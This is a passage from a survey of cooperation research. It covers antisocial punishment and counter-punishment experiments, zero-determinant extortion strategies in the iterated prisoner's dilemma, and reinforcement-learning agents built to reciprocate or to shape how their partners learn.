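People may choose a community that allows punishment after experiencing one that doesn't. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants move between a community with sanctions and one without. Most people started in the community without sanctions, but by the end nearly everyone was in the one with sanctions and contributing almost everything. Members punished one another individually, so the result supports having sanctions more than it supports a common fund.

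A group can avoid the expense of punishment by refusing to help free riders, or cooperators who fail to punish them, when they later need it. The refuser keeps c, so no one has a reason to leave refusing to others. But this works only if observers recognise the refusal as justified, and people with private opinions often don't.

### Punishing people who contribute

In Fehr and Gächter's first experiment, a few people also punished members who had contributed more than average. Some did so out of revenge, because they expected those members to punish them. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that this is common in some places. They ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, in fixed groups of four that played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each token a punisher spent took 3 tokens from the target.

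Antisocial punishment is punishment of someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished those who contributed less than they did, but differed greatly in antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston, while people in Muscat and Athens punished high contributors about as much as low ones. The table gives average contributions for half of the cities.

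| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no clear effect in the other five. Participants contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

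Punishing contributors is so damaging because punishment deters free-riding only if people who contribute more are punished less. Suppose Dan expects 5 punishment points if he contributes nothing and none if he contributes everything. He then earns 29 tokens by free-riding and 32 by contributing, so he contributes. If he also expects 2 points for contributing everything, he earns only 26 tokens that way, so he does better by free-riding even though the group punishes free riders as hard as before.

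Part of the correlation may arise because low contributions lead to antisocial punishment. Cities with low contributions in the first round, before anyone had punished, later had more antisocial punishment. But when Herrmann and colleagues compared groups within the same city and adjusted for each group's starting contributions, an extra point of antisocial punishment was still associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower.

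Revenge seems to be one cause. Across the cities, people who had just been punished spent more on antisocial punishment in the next round. They didn't know who had punished them, but they had reason to suspect high contributors. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. All the participants were students, so the results are a poor guide to how whole nations behave. A 2013 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange, covering 18 societies, similarly found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies with more trust.

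Most early models of punishment excluded antisocial punishment. David Rand and colleagues allowed it in a 2010 model and found that it could stop cooperation from evolving. Rand and Nowak (2011) found the same in a game that players could decline to join, where evolution favoured antisocial punishment and punishment no longer promoted cooperation. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012), in *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, extended this finding to populations divided into groups.

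Coordination helps less here, because defectors can coordinate too. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, allowed every possible strategy in a public goods game with punishment. Coordinated punishment of defectors emerged, but opportunists and antisocial punishers limited how long it lasted. Designers who let agents punish should therefore restrict whom they can punish, or leave punishment to an institution that follows a known rule. Herrmann and colleagues see antisocial punishment as another reason modern states discourage revenge and do the punishing themselves.

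*The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* reports that punishing contributors can help sustain cooperation when conditional cooperators punish people who cooperate unconditionally. This makes sense if the targets' unconditional contributions make free-riding worthwhile. The usual definition of anti-social punishment doesn't distinguish such cases from spite, because it is based only on who contributed more.

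### Counter-punishment

Fehr and Gächter's participants could not take revenge on a particular punisher. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a third stage that let participants do this. Cooperators then punished free riders less, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

An earlier version, Nikiforakis (2004), reports results for people who changed groups every round. Targets of punishment struck back 25% of the time, usually with as many points as they had received. In the last round, people contributed 3.1 tokens on average, compared with 1.8 without any punishment and 9.3 in a separate session where people could punish but not strike back. A one-in-four chance of revenge was apparently enough to deter many people from punishing.

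Later experiments make the effect on contributions look less certain. Andrighetto and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments that did not allow counter-punishment, and found no sign that it lowered cooperation. In their experiment, groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not members could counter-punish. Talking may let people explain a punishment before its target takes it as an attack.

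A longer game could also help, because a group that punishes heavily at first may need to punish little afterwards. Simon Gächter and colleagues found in 2008 that, over 50 rounds, punishment raised both contributions and earnings. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether this still holds when people can retaliate. Thirty groups of four in Melbourne played 30 rounds. A third of the groups couldn't punish, a third had one anonymous punishment stage per round, and the rest could keep punishing and retaliating within a round as long as anyone wanted to and still had tokens.

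Contributions averaged 5.2 tokens without punishment, 13.5 with one punishment stage and 12.6 with unlimited retaliation. Average earnings over the last 15 rounds were 22.7, 27.7 and 24.3, respectively. The single stage clearly raised earnings, which replicates the 2008 result. With unlimited retaliation, some groups fell into feuds that used up much of what they gained from cooperating, and earnings were not significantly higher than without punishment. With only ten groups per condition, the difference between the two kinds of punishment was not significant either.

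### Punishment between two players

When only two people interact, withholding cooperation already affects only the defector, so costly punishment adds less. In *Winners don't punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could also give up some of their own payoff to reduce their partner's by more. Having this option increased cooperation but not average earnings. The Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008) reports that the five highest earners among the 104 participants never used it. The most successful players responded to defection roughly as TFT does, while the least successful paid to punish.

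*When Punishment Pays* objects that these results are weak evidence about groups, where a player can't withhold cooperation from just one person. People in the experiment also had to choose between cooperating and punishing in each round, whereas in a public goods game they can do both. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect the result for pairs.

*The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) tested whether punishment works better when one player is stronger than the other. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well did not make them any more likely to do so. In some conditions, punishment made them more likely to keep defecting and to retaliate.

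## Extortion strategies, from 2012

A player can also use conditional cooperation to exploit a partner. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player who remembers only the last round can fix how her score relates to her partner's, whatever the partner does. She can fix it so that her partner does best by cooperating in every round, while she keeps most of the gains.

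### How one player fixes the terms

Suppose Ann and Bob play a very long match. With an extortion strategy, Ann can force their average scores per round to satisfy

Ann's score − P = χ × (Bob's score − P),

where P is what each gets when both defect and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. TFT forces the same relation with χ = 1, which makes the two scores equal.

With Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), Ann can enforce χ = 3 by cooperating with the probabilities in the last column.

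| Last round | Ann's gain over P | Bob's gain over P | Ann's gain minus three times Bob's | Chance that Ann cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only Bob defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Ann defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the fourth column divided by 26, plus 1 if Ann cooperated in the last round. The fourth column divided by 26 is therefore the expected change in Ann's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long match, she switches from cooperating to defecting as often as she switches back, give or take once, so these changes average zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, so Ann gains three times as much as Bob.

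*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a proof along these lines. In Press and Dyson's original proof, Ann chooses her probabilities so that a determinant, a number calculated from a matrix, equals zero. Game theorists therefore call the whole class zero-determinant strategies. It includes the equalizers described earlier, with which Ann can hold Bob's score at any value from P to R. She cannot fix her own score this way.

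The proof holds however Bob plays, so he can't escape the relation by remembering more rounds or changing his strategy quickly. He can only choose where on the line the two scores end up.

### How a selfish learner ends up cooperating

If Bob plays ALLC, Ann cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Each would get 3 if both always cooperated. If Bob plays ALLD, both average 1. They also average 1 if he plays TFT. TFT keeps their scores equal in the long run, while Ann's strategy keeps her gain above 1 point at three times his, so both gains must be zero.

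Suppose that Bob learns by making small changes to his strategy and keeping those that raise his score. Both players have been defecting, and he tries cooperating once. He loses 1 point, but Ann may cooperate in the next round, and each time she cooperates while he defects, she has an even chance of cooperating again. On average, his experiment leads her to cooperate 7/13 times, and he gains 4 points each time she does. Overall, he gains about 1.15 points and Ann gains about 3.46.

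Bob has been rewarded for cooperating, so he does more of it. Every change that raises his score raises Ann's by three times as much, and his score is highest when he always cooperates. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner with χ = 5. In every run the learner ended at full cooperation, scoring 1.59 points a round while the extortioner scored 3.94. They found no case in which a learner got stuck before reaching full cooperation, but they did not prove that a learner always reaches it.

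As χ grows, Ann's best possible score approaches 4.33 and Bob's approaches 1, so he has less reason to cooperate. Once Bob cooperates unconditionally, Ann could get 5 points a round by defecting every time, but if he is still learning, he would then stop cooperating.

Press and Dyson distinguish this kind of learner from a player with a "theory of mind", who realises that Ann might change her strategy in response to his. For such a player the match resembles the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. He may refuse to cooperate, hoping she will offer better terms. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing achieves nothing.

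### Extortion in populations

Extortioners do badly against each other. If Ann's gain must be three times Bob's and Bob's must be three times Ann's, both gains are zero. An extortioner therefore needs other kinds of partner, and it does well against unconditional cooperators (ALLC). With the strategy above, a population of only these two types would settle at four extortioners for every five ALLC players.

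Hilbe and colleagues found that evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of about ten players or fewer in their simulations. A player in a small group can get ahead by lowering the others' scores, but a strategy's score against copies of itself matters more in a large group. Extortioners could still help cooperation get started in large populations. An extortioner earns the same as a defector when the two meet, so extortioners can spread among defectors by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace the extortioners.

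Generous zero-determinant strategies do better. A generous player measures both scores from R and takes the larger share of any shortfall:

R − Ann's score = χ × (R − Bob's score).

If Bob always cooperates, both get R. If he doesn't, both get less than R, and Ann falls further short. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that in the donation game, selection can replace any zero-determinant strategy that does not fully cooperate with its own kind. Generous strategies resist replacement in a large population if χ is less than 2, that is, if the generous player's shortfall is less than twice the partner's. They counted a strategy as resistant if no newcomer had a better chance of taking over than one that earned exactly the same as the residents. When they let populations evolve across all strategies that remember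 one round, the larger populations spent over 100 times as long near these generous strategies as they would have by chance.

Whether extortion survives also depends on how players change strategies. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, placed players on networks. Extortion died out when players imitated successful neighbours. When they instead tried strategies at random and tended to keep those that did well, extortioners could survive, and so could ALLC players, who earn something from an extortioner but only lose to a defector.

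Extortion works best when the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they gained at first by adjusting to their hosts, but the hosts came to use extortion and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slower side won because the faster side kept adjusting to the slower side's terms.

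### How people respond

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. The game used Axelrod's payoffs, at 10 cents a point. Two programs were extortioners, a strong one with χ = 3 and a mild one with χ = 1.5, and the other two were generous, with the same two factors. For each program, the table shows the average it would earn in a very long match against someone who always cooperates and the average it earned against the students, both in euro cents per round.

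| Program | Against full cooperation | In the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37.3 | 19.2 |
| Mild extortion | 33.1 | 20.8 |
| Mild generosity | 30.0 | 23.5 |
| Strong generosity | 30.0 | 23.7 |

The extortioners outscored their partners, as the theory requires, but earned less than the generous programs. Students averaged about 13 cents a round against the strong extortioner and about 28 cents against the strongly generous program. They cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortioners and 68% with generous programs. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner had stopped cooperating altogether, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

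Cooperating 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner cost a student 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. That is close to the 3-to-1 ratio in many punishment experiments, although these students could punish only by refusing to cooperate. Slow learning could explain some of the resistance, but the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating. Hilbe and colleagues therefore gave more weight to fairness, which more than half the students said had affected their choices. A student playing a generous program could earn the most and equalize the scores with the same choices, but a student playing an extortioner had to give up some earnings to make the scores equal.

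This resistance may depend on believing that the other player is a person. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which people knew they were playing a computer and had longer to learn. By the end, they cooperated about as much with extortioners as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners averaged more than R. The two experiments don't conflict if people refuse unfair terms mainly to punish another person or change that person's behaviour, since neither motive makes much sense against a program.

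People also try extortion. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down. Power also helps players extort, as in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where some players could replace their partner. Of the 29 groups where this was possible, 13 had an extortioner. Extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while players with the same power who did not extort averaged 22.1.

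### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

These results led theorists to sort strategies by what they guarantee against any opponent. A partner strategy cooperates fully with its own kind, and if the other player's defections push its score below R, that player gets less than R too. Generous TFT is a partner as long as it forgives less than the limit given earlier. A rival strategy, such as ALLD or extortion, never averages less than the other player. ALLC is neither, since a defector can outscore it and earn more than R. TFT is both in an endless match without mistakes, but two TFT players who make mistakes no longer sustain cooperation.

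Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for "friendly rivals", strategies that cooperate with each other and never earn less than their opponent, even when players occasionally make the wrong move. A friendly rival has to forgive accidental defections but punish deliberate ones, without knowing which is which. Among strategies that never choose at random, none that remember only one round qualify, and only 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do. About 7 trillion strategies that remember three rounds qualify, but these are fewer than one in two million of the strategies with that memory.

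One friendly rival with a three-round memory follows rules simple enough to state in words. It is called CAPRI, after their initials:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after your own mistake.
- Punish the other player's defection once.
- Recover cooperation if either player cooperates after mutual defection.
- In all other cases, defect.

Like contrite TFT, CAPRI recovers from a single accidental defection, but it does not keep a running record of who is in good standing. It defects whenever the last three rounds do not match any of the patterns in its rules.

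Two rounds of memory would be too few for these rules. Suppose Bob defects, accepts Ann's punishment and immediately defects again. If Ann remembers only the last two rounds, she sees that she defected and then he did, which looks just like her own mistake followed by his punishment. Following the rules, she would accept it, and he could repeat this forever. With a third round in memory, she can see that he defected first.

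Friendly-rival strategies need more memory in larger groups. Murase and Baek (2021) note in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* that such a strategy needs a memory of at least n rounds in a group of n players. Their design uses 2n − 1 rounds, or five for three players.

Evolution doesn't necessarily find such rare strategies, though a designer can install one directly. In their 2020 simulations, Murase and Baek supplied CAPRI as a ready-made mutant, and it dominated simpler strategies under most conditions. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) simulated populations that could evolve any non-random strategy with up to three rounds of memory. Friendly rivals played only a small part when everyone interacted with everyone, but became dominant when players interacted within small groups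 and sometimes copied players from other groups.

### Refusing to be taught

TFT specifies how to answer each defection, but it protects an agent only as long as the agent keeps using it. Against the χ = 3 extortioner, TFT earns 1 point a round and full cooperation earns 1.91. An agent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will therefore abandon TFT, and every step towards being exploited will look like an improvement. (Later work on deep reinforcement learning built agents that deliberately shape what their partners learn.)

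An agent can defend itself by choosing a partner strategy or a friendly rival before the match and keeping to it even when giving way would raise its score. If the exploiter also learns, it will then be the one to adapt, because its own score is highest when it cooperates fully, which gives both players 3 points a round. Suppose Bob holds out at 1 point a round until Ann accepts equal terms. He scores more than he would by giving in at once if she accepts before about 55% of the match has passed.

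Holding out fails against an extortioner that never changes, because Bob then gives up 0.91 points a round for nothing. He does better to leave if he can find a fairer partner. Two players who both insist on extortion will also stay at mutual defection, so the agent should hold out only for equal terms. (Whether such a refusal amounts to a threat is a separate dispute.)

An agent also has to notice that the terms are unequal, which is hard from single moves. The extortioner above cooperates 64% of the time with a full cooperator and often cooperates even after being exploited, so it can pass for a conditional cooperator that makes mistakes. Comparing total scores over many rounds would expose it only if the agent knows what each outcome is worth to the other side. CAPRI doesn't need this information because its rules depend only on who cooperated and who defected.

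## Conditional cooperation in deep reinforcement learning, from 2017

Every rule described so far, from TFT to CAPRI, assumes that each move is plainly either cooperation or defection. But a delivery robot that shares a corridor with another firm's robot can turn, speed up or wait, and whether that helps or harms the other robot depends on what happens over the next minute. Since 2017, researchers have tried to build conditional cooperators for settings like this with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward.

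### Why tit for tat does not carry over

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced Coins, the game usually used as a test. Two players, Red and Blue, move around a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. The pair does best if each takes only its own colour, though each is tempted to take everything. The only actions are up, down, left and right, so a step to the left could be the start of an attempt to take the other player's coin or just a detour.

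Training alone doesn't solve the problem. Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which agents learn by playing one another. When Lerer and Peysakhovich rewarded each agent for its own points, both learned to grab every coin and finished with about 2 points each. When they rewarded each agent for the sum of both players' points, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned 68 each. But these agents cooperated unconditionally, like ALLC, and when one met a selfish agent, it finished at −56 and the selfish agent at 109.

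An agent that sees only the current board can't tell whether its partner has just stolen a coin, so it needs some memory to reciprocate. But memory alone doesn't ensure that selfish learners will cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained such learners on the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, let them see both players' last moves, and started each match as if both had just cooperated. The learners could have learned TFT, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, but they cooperated reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice. A few TFT players can invade a population of defectors because they sometimes meet each other, but two learners that train only with each other can't benefit in this way.

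### Approximate Markov tit for tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore built the retaliation by hand. Their agent, approximate Markov tit for tat (amTFT), first learns a cooperative policy (a rule for choosing actions) by training on joint reward, and a selfish policy by training on its own reward. It then plays a single match with an unknown partner and switches between the two policies as follows.

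1. Start with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's actions, estimate how much more the partner can expect to earn from it than from the action the cooperative policy would have chosen, assuming that both cooperate afterwards. This is the debit.
3. Add the debit to a running total, W.
4. When W exceeds a threshold T, play the selfish policy for k steps, with k long enough that the partner loses more than α times W.
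5. Reset W to zero and return to the cooperative policy.

The agent can estimate the debit by simulating many copies of the game from the current position. In half of them, the partner repeats the action it took, and in the other half it takes the cooperative action instead. Both players then cooperate, and the debit is the difference in the partner's average reward. A neural network could estimate the debit faster, but its small errors add up over hundreds of steps. A network trained only on games between cooperative agents also has no basis for valuing a theft, because those agents never steal. Lerer and Peysakhovich got a network to work in Coins only after extra training on games where one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves.

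Suppose Blue plays amTFT with T = 0.5 and α = 2, and Red takes a blue coin. Blue's simulations show that the theft left Red about 1 point better off, and this gain is added to the debit W, which doesn't include the 2 points Blue lost. W is now above 0.5, so Blue has to take more than 2 points from Red. Over a whole match, Red earns 66 points less when both sides play selfishly than when both cooperate, so a punishment lasting a little over 3% of the match is enough. During the punishment, Blue picks up red coins too. It then goes back to taking only blue ones, whatever Red did. TFT would have waited for Red to cooperate first, so in this respect amTFT is closer to win-stay, lose-shift.

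Lerer and Peysakhovich prove when this deters a partner. Let d* be the most that a partner can gain from a single departure from cooperation. If, in every situation,

(partner's future payoff if both cooperate) − (its future payoff if both are selfish) > d*/δ,

then the partner does best by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent is cooperating. In the donation game, d* is c and the difference on the left is (b − c)/(1 − δ), so the condition simplifies to δ > c/b, exactly as for TFT. The proof assumes that the agent's estimates are exact and that selfish play is the best reply to selfish play during a punishment of any length. It also assumes that any two ways of cooperating fit together, which rules out games where the players must first agree on who does what.

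### Judging by value or by action

The table shows how four strategies did in Coins. The first column shows what a strategy earns with a copy of itself. Safety is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against another defector. The incentive is how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy than by always defecting.

| | With itself | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
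|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 2 | 0 | −59 |

A defector earned 109 points against the pure cooperator and 32 against amTFT. It would have earned 65 by cooperating with amTFT. But 32 is still far more than the 2 points it would get against another defector, because amTFT resumes cooperating after every punishment and a committed defector exploits this each time. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

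Grim has the same two policies as amTFT but switches permanently to the selfish one as soon as its partner takes any action that its own cooperative policy would not have taken. It behaved almost exactly like a defector, even with a copy of itself. For example, if Red's coin lies up and to the left, Red can go up first or left first without harming Blue, but Grim treats one of these routes as a defection. amTFT gives a harmless detour a debit of about zero, so it can cooperate with partners that learned to cooperate in a slightly different way.

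Lerer and Peysakhovich also changed the video game Pong so that a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. The pair does best if neither player scores, and agents trained on joint reward learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Two amTFT agents averaged −2 points, compared with −7 for either two selfish agents or two Grim agents.

In another test, they fixed one player's strategy in Coins and trained a new selfish agent against it. Against a pure cooperator the new agent learned to steal, and against amTFT it learned to cooperate, which left both players better off. This is the most direct evidence that amTFT resists exploitation by partners that learn, though it comes from one small game. They tried the same test in Pong, but training was too unstable.

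### Judging by results

amTFT has to see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed an agent that looks only at its own rewards, much as a cartel member might look only at the market price. It still learns a cooperative and a selfish policy beforehand. During a match it cooperates as long as its average reward stays above

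(1 − λ) × (its average if both cooperate) + λ × (its average if only it cooperates),

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is. In the long run, two guarantees hold. The agent settles into full cooperation with a cooperator, and a partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection.

A partner can still cheat within the margin. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 0.05, the threshold is 1.85. A partner who cooperates at first and then defects in just under one round in twenty keeps the agent's average above the threshold and earns about 2.05 a round instead of 2. A lower λ limits this cheating but makes the agent more likely to punish a partner when payoffs are low by chance.

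Peysakhovich and Lerer tried the rule in Fishery, where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. Those left uncaught swim to the other side and mature, where they are worth 3. A cooperator leaves the young fish for its partner. An agent following the rule can detect defection only from a drop in its own catch. It cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors. A partner that has defected can restore cooperation faster by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

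Judging by results works less well when the results take a long time to show, as they can. In a risky version of the Pong game, the player who concedes a point loses 20 points with probability 1/10, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same, but a defector may score several times before the other player loses anything. The table uses the same measures as the one for Coins.

| | Pong: with itself | Safety | Incentive | Risky Pong: with itself | Safety | Incentive |
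|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Judging by results | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. In risky Pong, a partner did better by defecting against the simpler rule, but still did better by cooperating with amTFT, which estimates the expected effect of each action.

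An agent that judges by results can also blame a partner for bad luck. Suppose Bob has to choose between two dice to decide how he and Ann split some money, and he picks the one that nearly always gives an even split. If an unlucky roll leaves Ann with less, an agent that looks only at results counts this as defection. People often make the same mistake. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite a 2009 experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which people responded strongly to the roll, even though they could see which die the other person had chosen. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent would have to combine both kinds of evidence.

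### Learning what to reciprocate

Both designs switch between two fixed policies, which is awkward when cooperation comes in degrees. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents to match how nicely others behave. A neural network learns to estimate an action's niceness, meaning how much it raises or lowers the other player's expected reward. These "imitators" learn alongside a selfish agent and receive the game's ordinary reward minus a penalty that grows with the squared difference between their own recent niceness and the selfish agent's. Older actions count for less, so imitators eventually forgive past selfish behavior.

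In Coins, the network learned to rate taking the other player's coin at −0.35 and taking one's own at about zero. Pairs with an imitator did better than selfish pairs but didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT responds to theft by changing its behaviour completely, which a learning partner notices more easily than a gradual shift.

The imitators' main advantage is that they work in larger groups. In Cleanup, five players eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. With four imitators, the selfish agent learned to lead regular cleaning trips, and the imitators joined in. Eccles and colleagues then replaced the imitators with copies of this now cooperative agent and let them keep learning. The copies soon cleaned less and total rewards fell, so the selfish agent had been cooperating only because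 the others reciprocated.

amTFT would struggle in Cleanup because the best joint plan has some players clean while others eat, so there is no single cooperative policy to compare each player with. Imitators have a different restriction. They judge their own niceness with a network trained on the selfish agent's actions, so all players need the same abilities and payoffs. A buyer and a seller would not qualify.

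### Shaping how a partner learns

An agent can also learn reciprocity by taking into account that its partner is learning. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, called this method LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy to raise its own expected reward and treats the partner's policy as fixed. A LOLA learner first works out how the partner will change its policy in its next learning step, then adjusts its own policy to make that change more favourable. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two players' policies and V₁ and V₂ for their expected rewards, LOLA adds a term proportional to

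(∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first factor is how much a change in the partner's policy matters to the agent, and the second is how much the agent can influence the direction of that change.

The donation game shows why this can lead to TFT. Suppose Ann cooperates with probability p after Bob cooperates and q after he defects, while Bob cooperates at a rate that doesn't depend on her moves. Cooperating only loses Ann points, so an ordinary learner in her place would lower both p and q. But each time Bob cooperates, he gives up c and gains δ(p − q)b on average in the next round, so if Ann widens the gap between p and q, Bob's next learning step will make him more cooperative. A LOLA learner's update includes this benefit, which pushes p towards 1 and q towards 0.

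Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, and pairs of LOLA learners −1.06. LOLA learners played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. In a version of the game Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour. The LOLA agents had access to the parameters of their partner's neural network. When they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour, the share of coins in their own colour fell to about 60%.

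LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to this kind of arrogance and proposes a more stable version. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) and *LOQA* (2024) also address problems with LOLA.

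Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a much simpler rule, and showed that LOLA and LOQA implicitly follow versions of it. An action's advantage is how much better it is for a player than that player's average prospects in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage for the agent. Advantage Alignment uses this adjusted figure instead:

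agent's advantage + β × (sum of the agent's past advantages) × (partner's advantage),

where β sets the strength of the effect and older advantages count for less. Suppose β is 1 and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner. If past dealings have gone well and the sum is 0.5, the figure is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so training makes the helpful action more likely. If they have gone badly and the sum is −0.5, the figure is −2.5 and the action becomes less likely. This is reciprocity in a form that an ordinary training algorithm can use, and in the prisoner's dilemma the agents learned something close to TFT.

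Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment in a negotiation game, where two agents divide items that they value differently. Selfish agents claimed everything. Agents trained on joint reward did well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them and they never learned to retaliate. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted a player that always claimed everything. In Commons Harvest, five copies of an agent shared an orchard with two exploiters and could see only the area around them. On a scale where 0 is a random player and 1 is a trained exploiter, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and the best alternative 0.94. The figure comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) later applied the method to language models, which also learned to play greedily under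 ordinary training.

### Cooperation from mutual extortion

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that extortion explains why agents that try to manipulate each other's learning end up cooperating. A learning-aware agent that faces only ordinary learners learns extortion strategies like those of Press and Dyson, which train the partner to cooperate on unfair terms. When two such agents meet, each one's extortion pushes the other to cooperate more, until both cooperate fully.

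Learning-aware agents learn to cooperate only if they train with both ordinary learners and other learning-aware agents. Ordinary learners teach them that their behaviour can change a partner's, and other learning-aware agents make extortion unprofitable. A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate when they look only a few learning steps ahead, but try to extort each other and both do badly when they look many steps ahead.

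Meulemans and colleagues gave their agents a memory that spans many matches, so the agents could watch a partner learn without reading its parameters. In a two-player version of Cleanup, these agents shared the cleaning fairly evenly with each other but got ordinary learners to do more of it. The ordinary learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by older methods. Designers who want an agent to treat weaker partners fairly would need more than this training.

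*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for separate ordinary learners. Its agents played half their matches against each other and half against randomly generated strategies whose moves depended only on the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer this and adapt during each 100-round match. With either of two training methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When Weis and colleagues identified the partner at the start, or left out the random strategies, the agents learned to defect.

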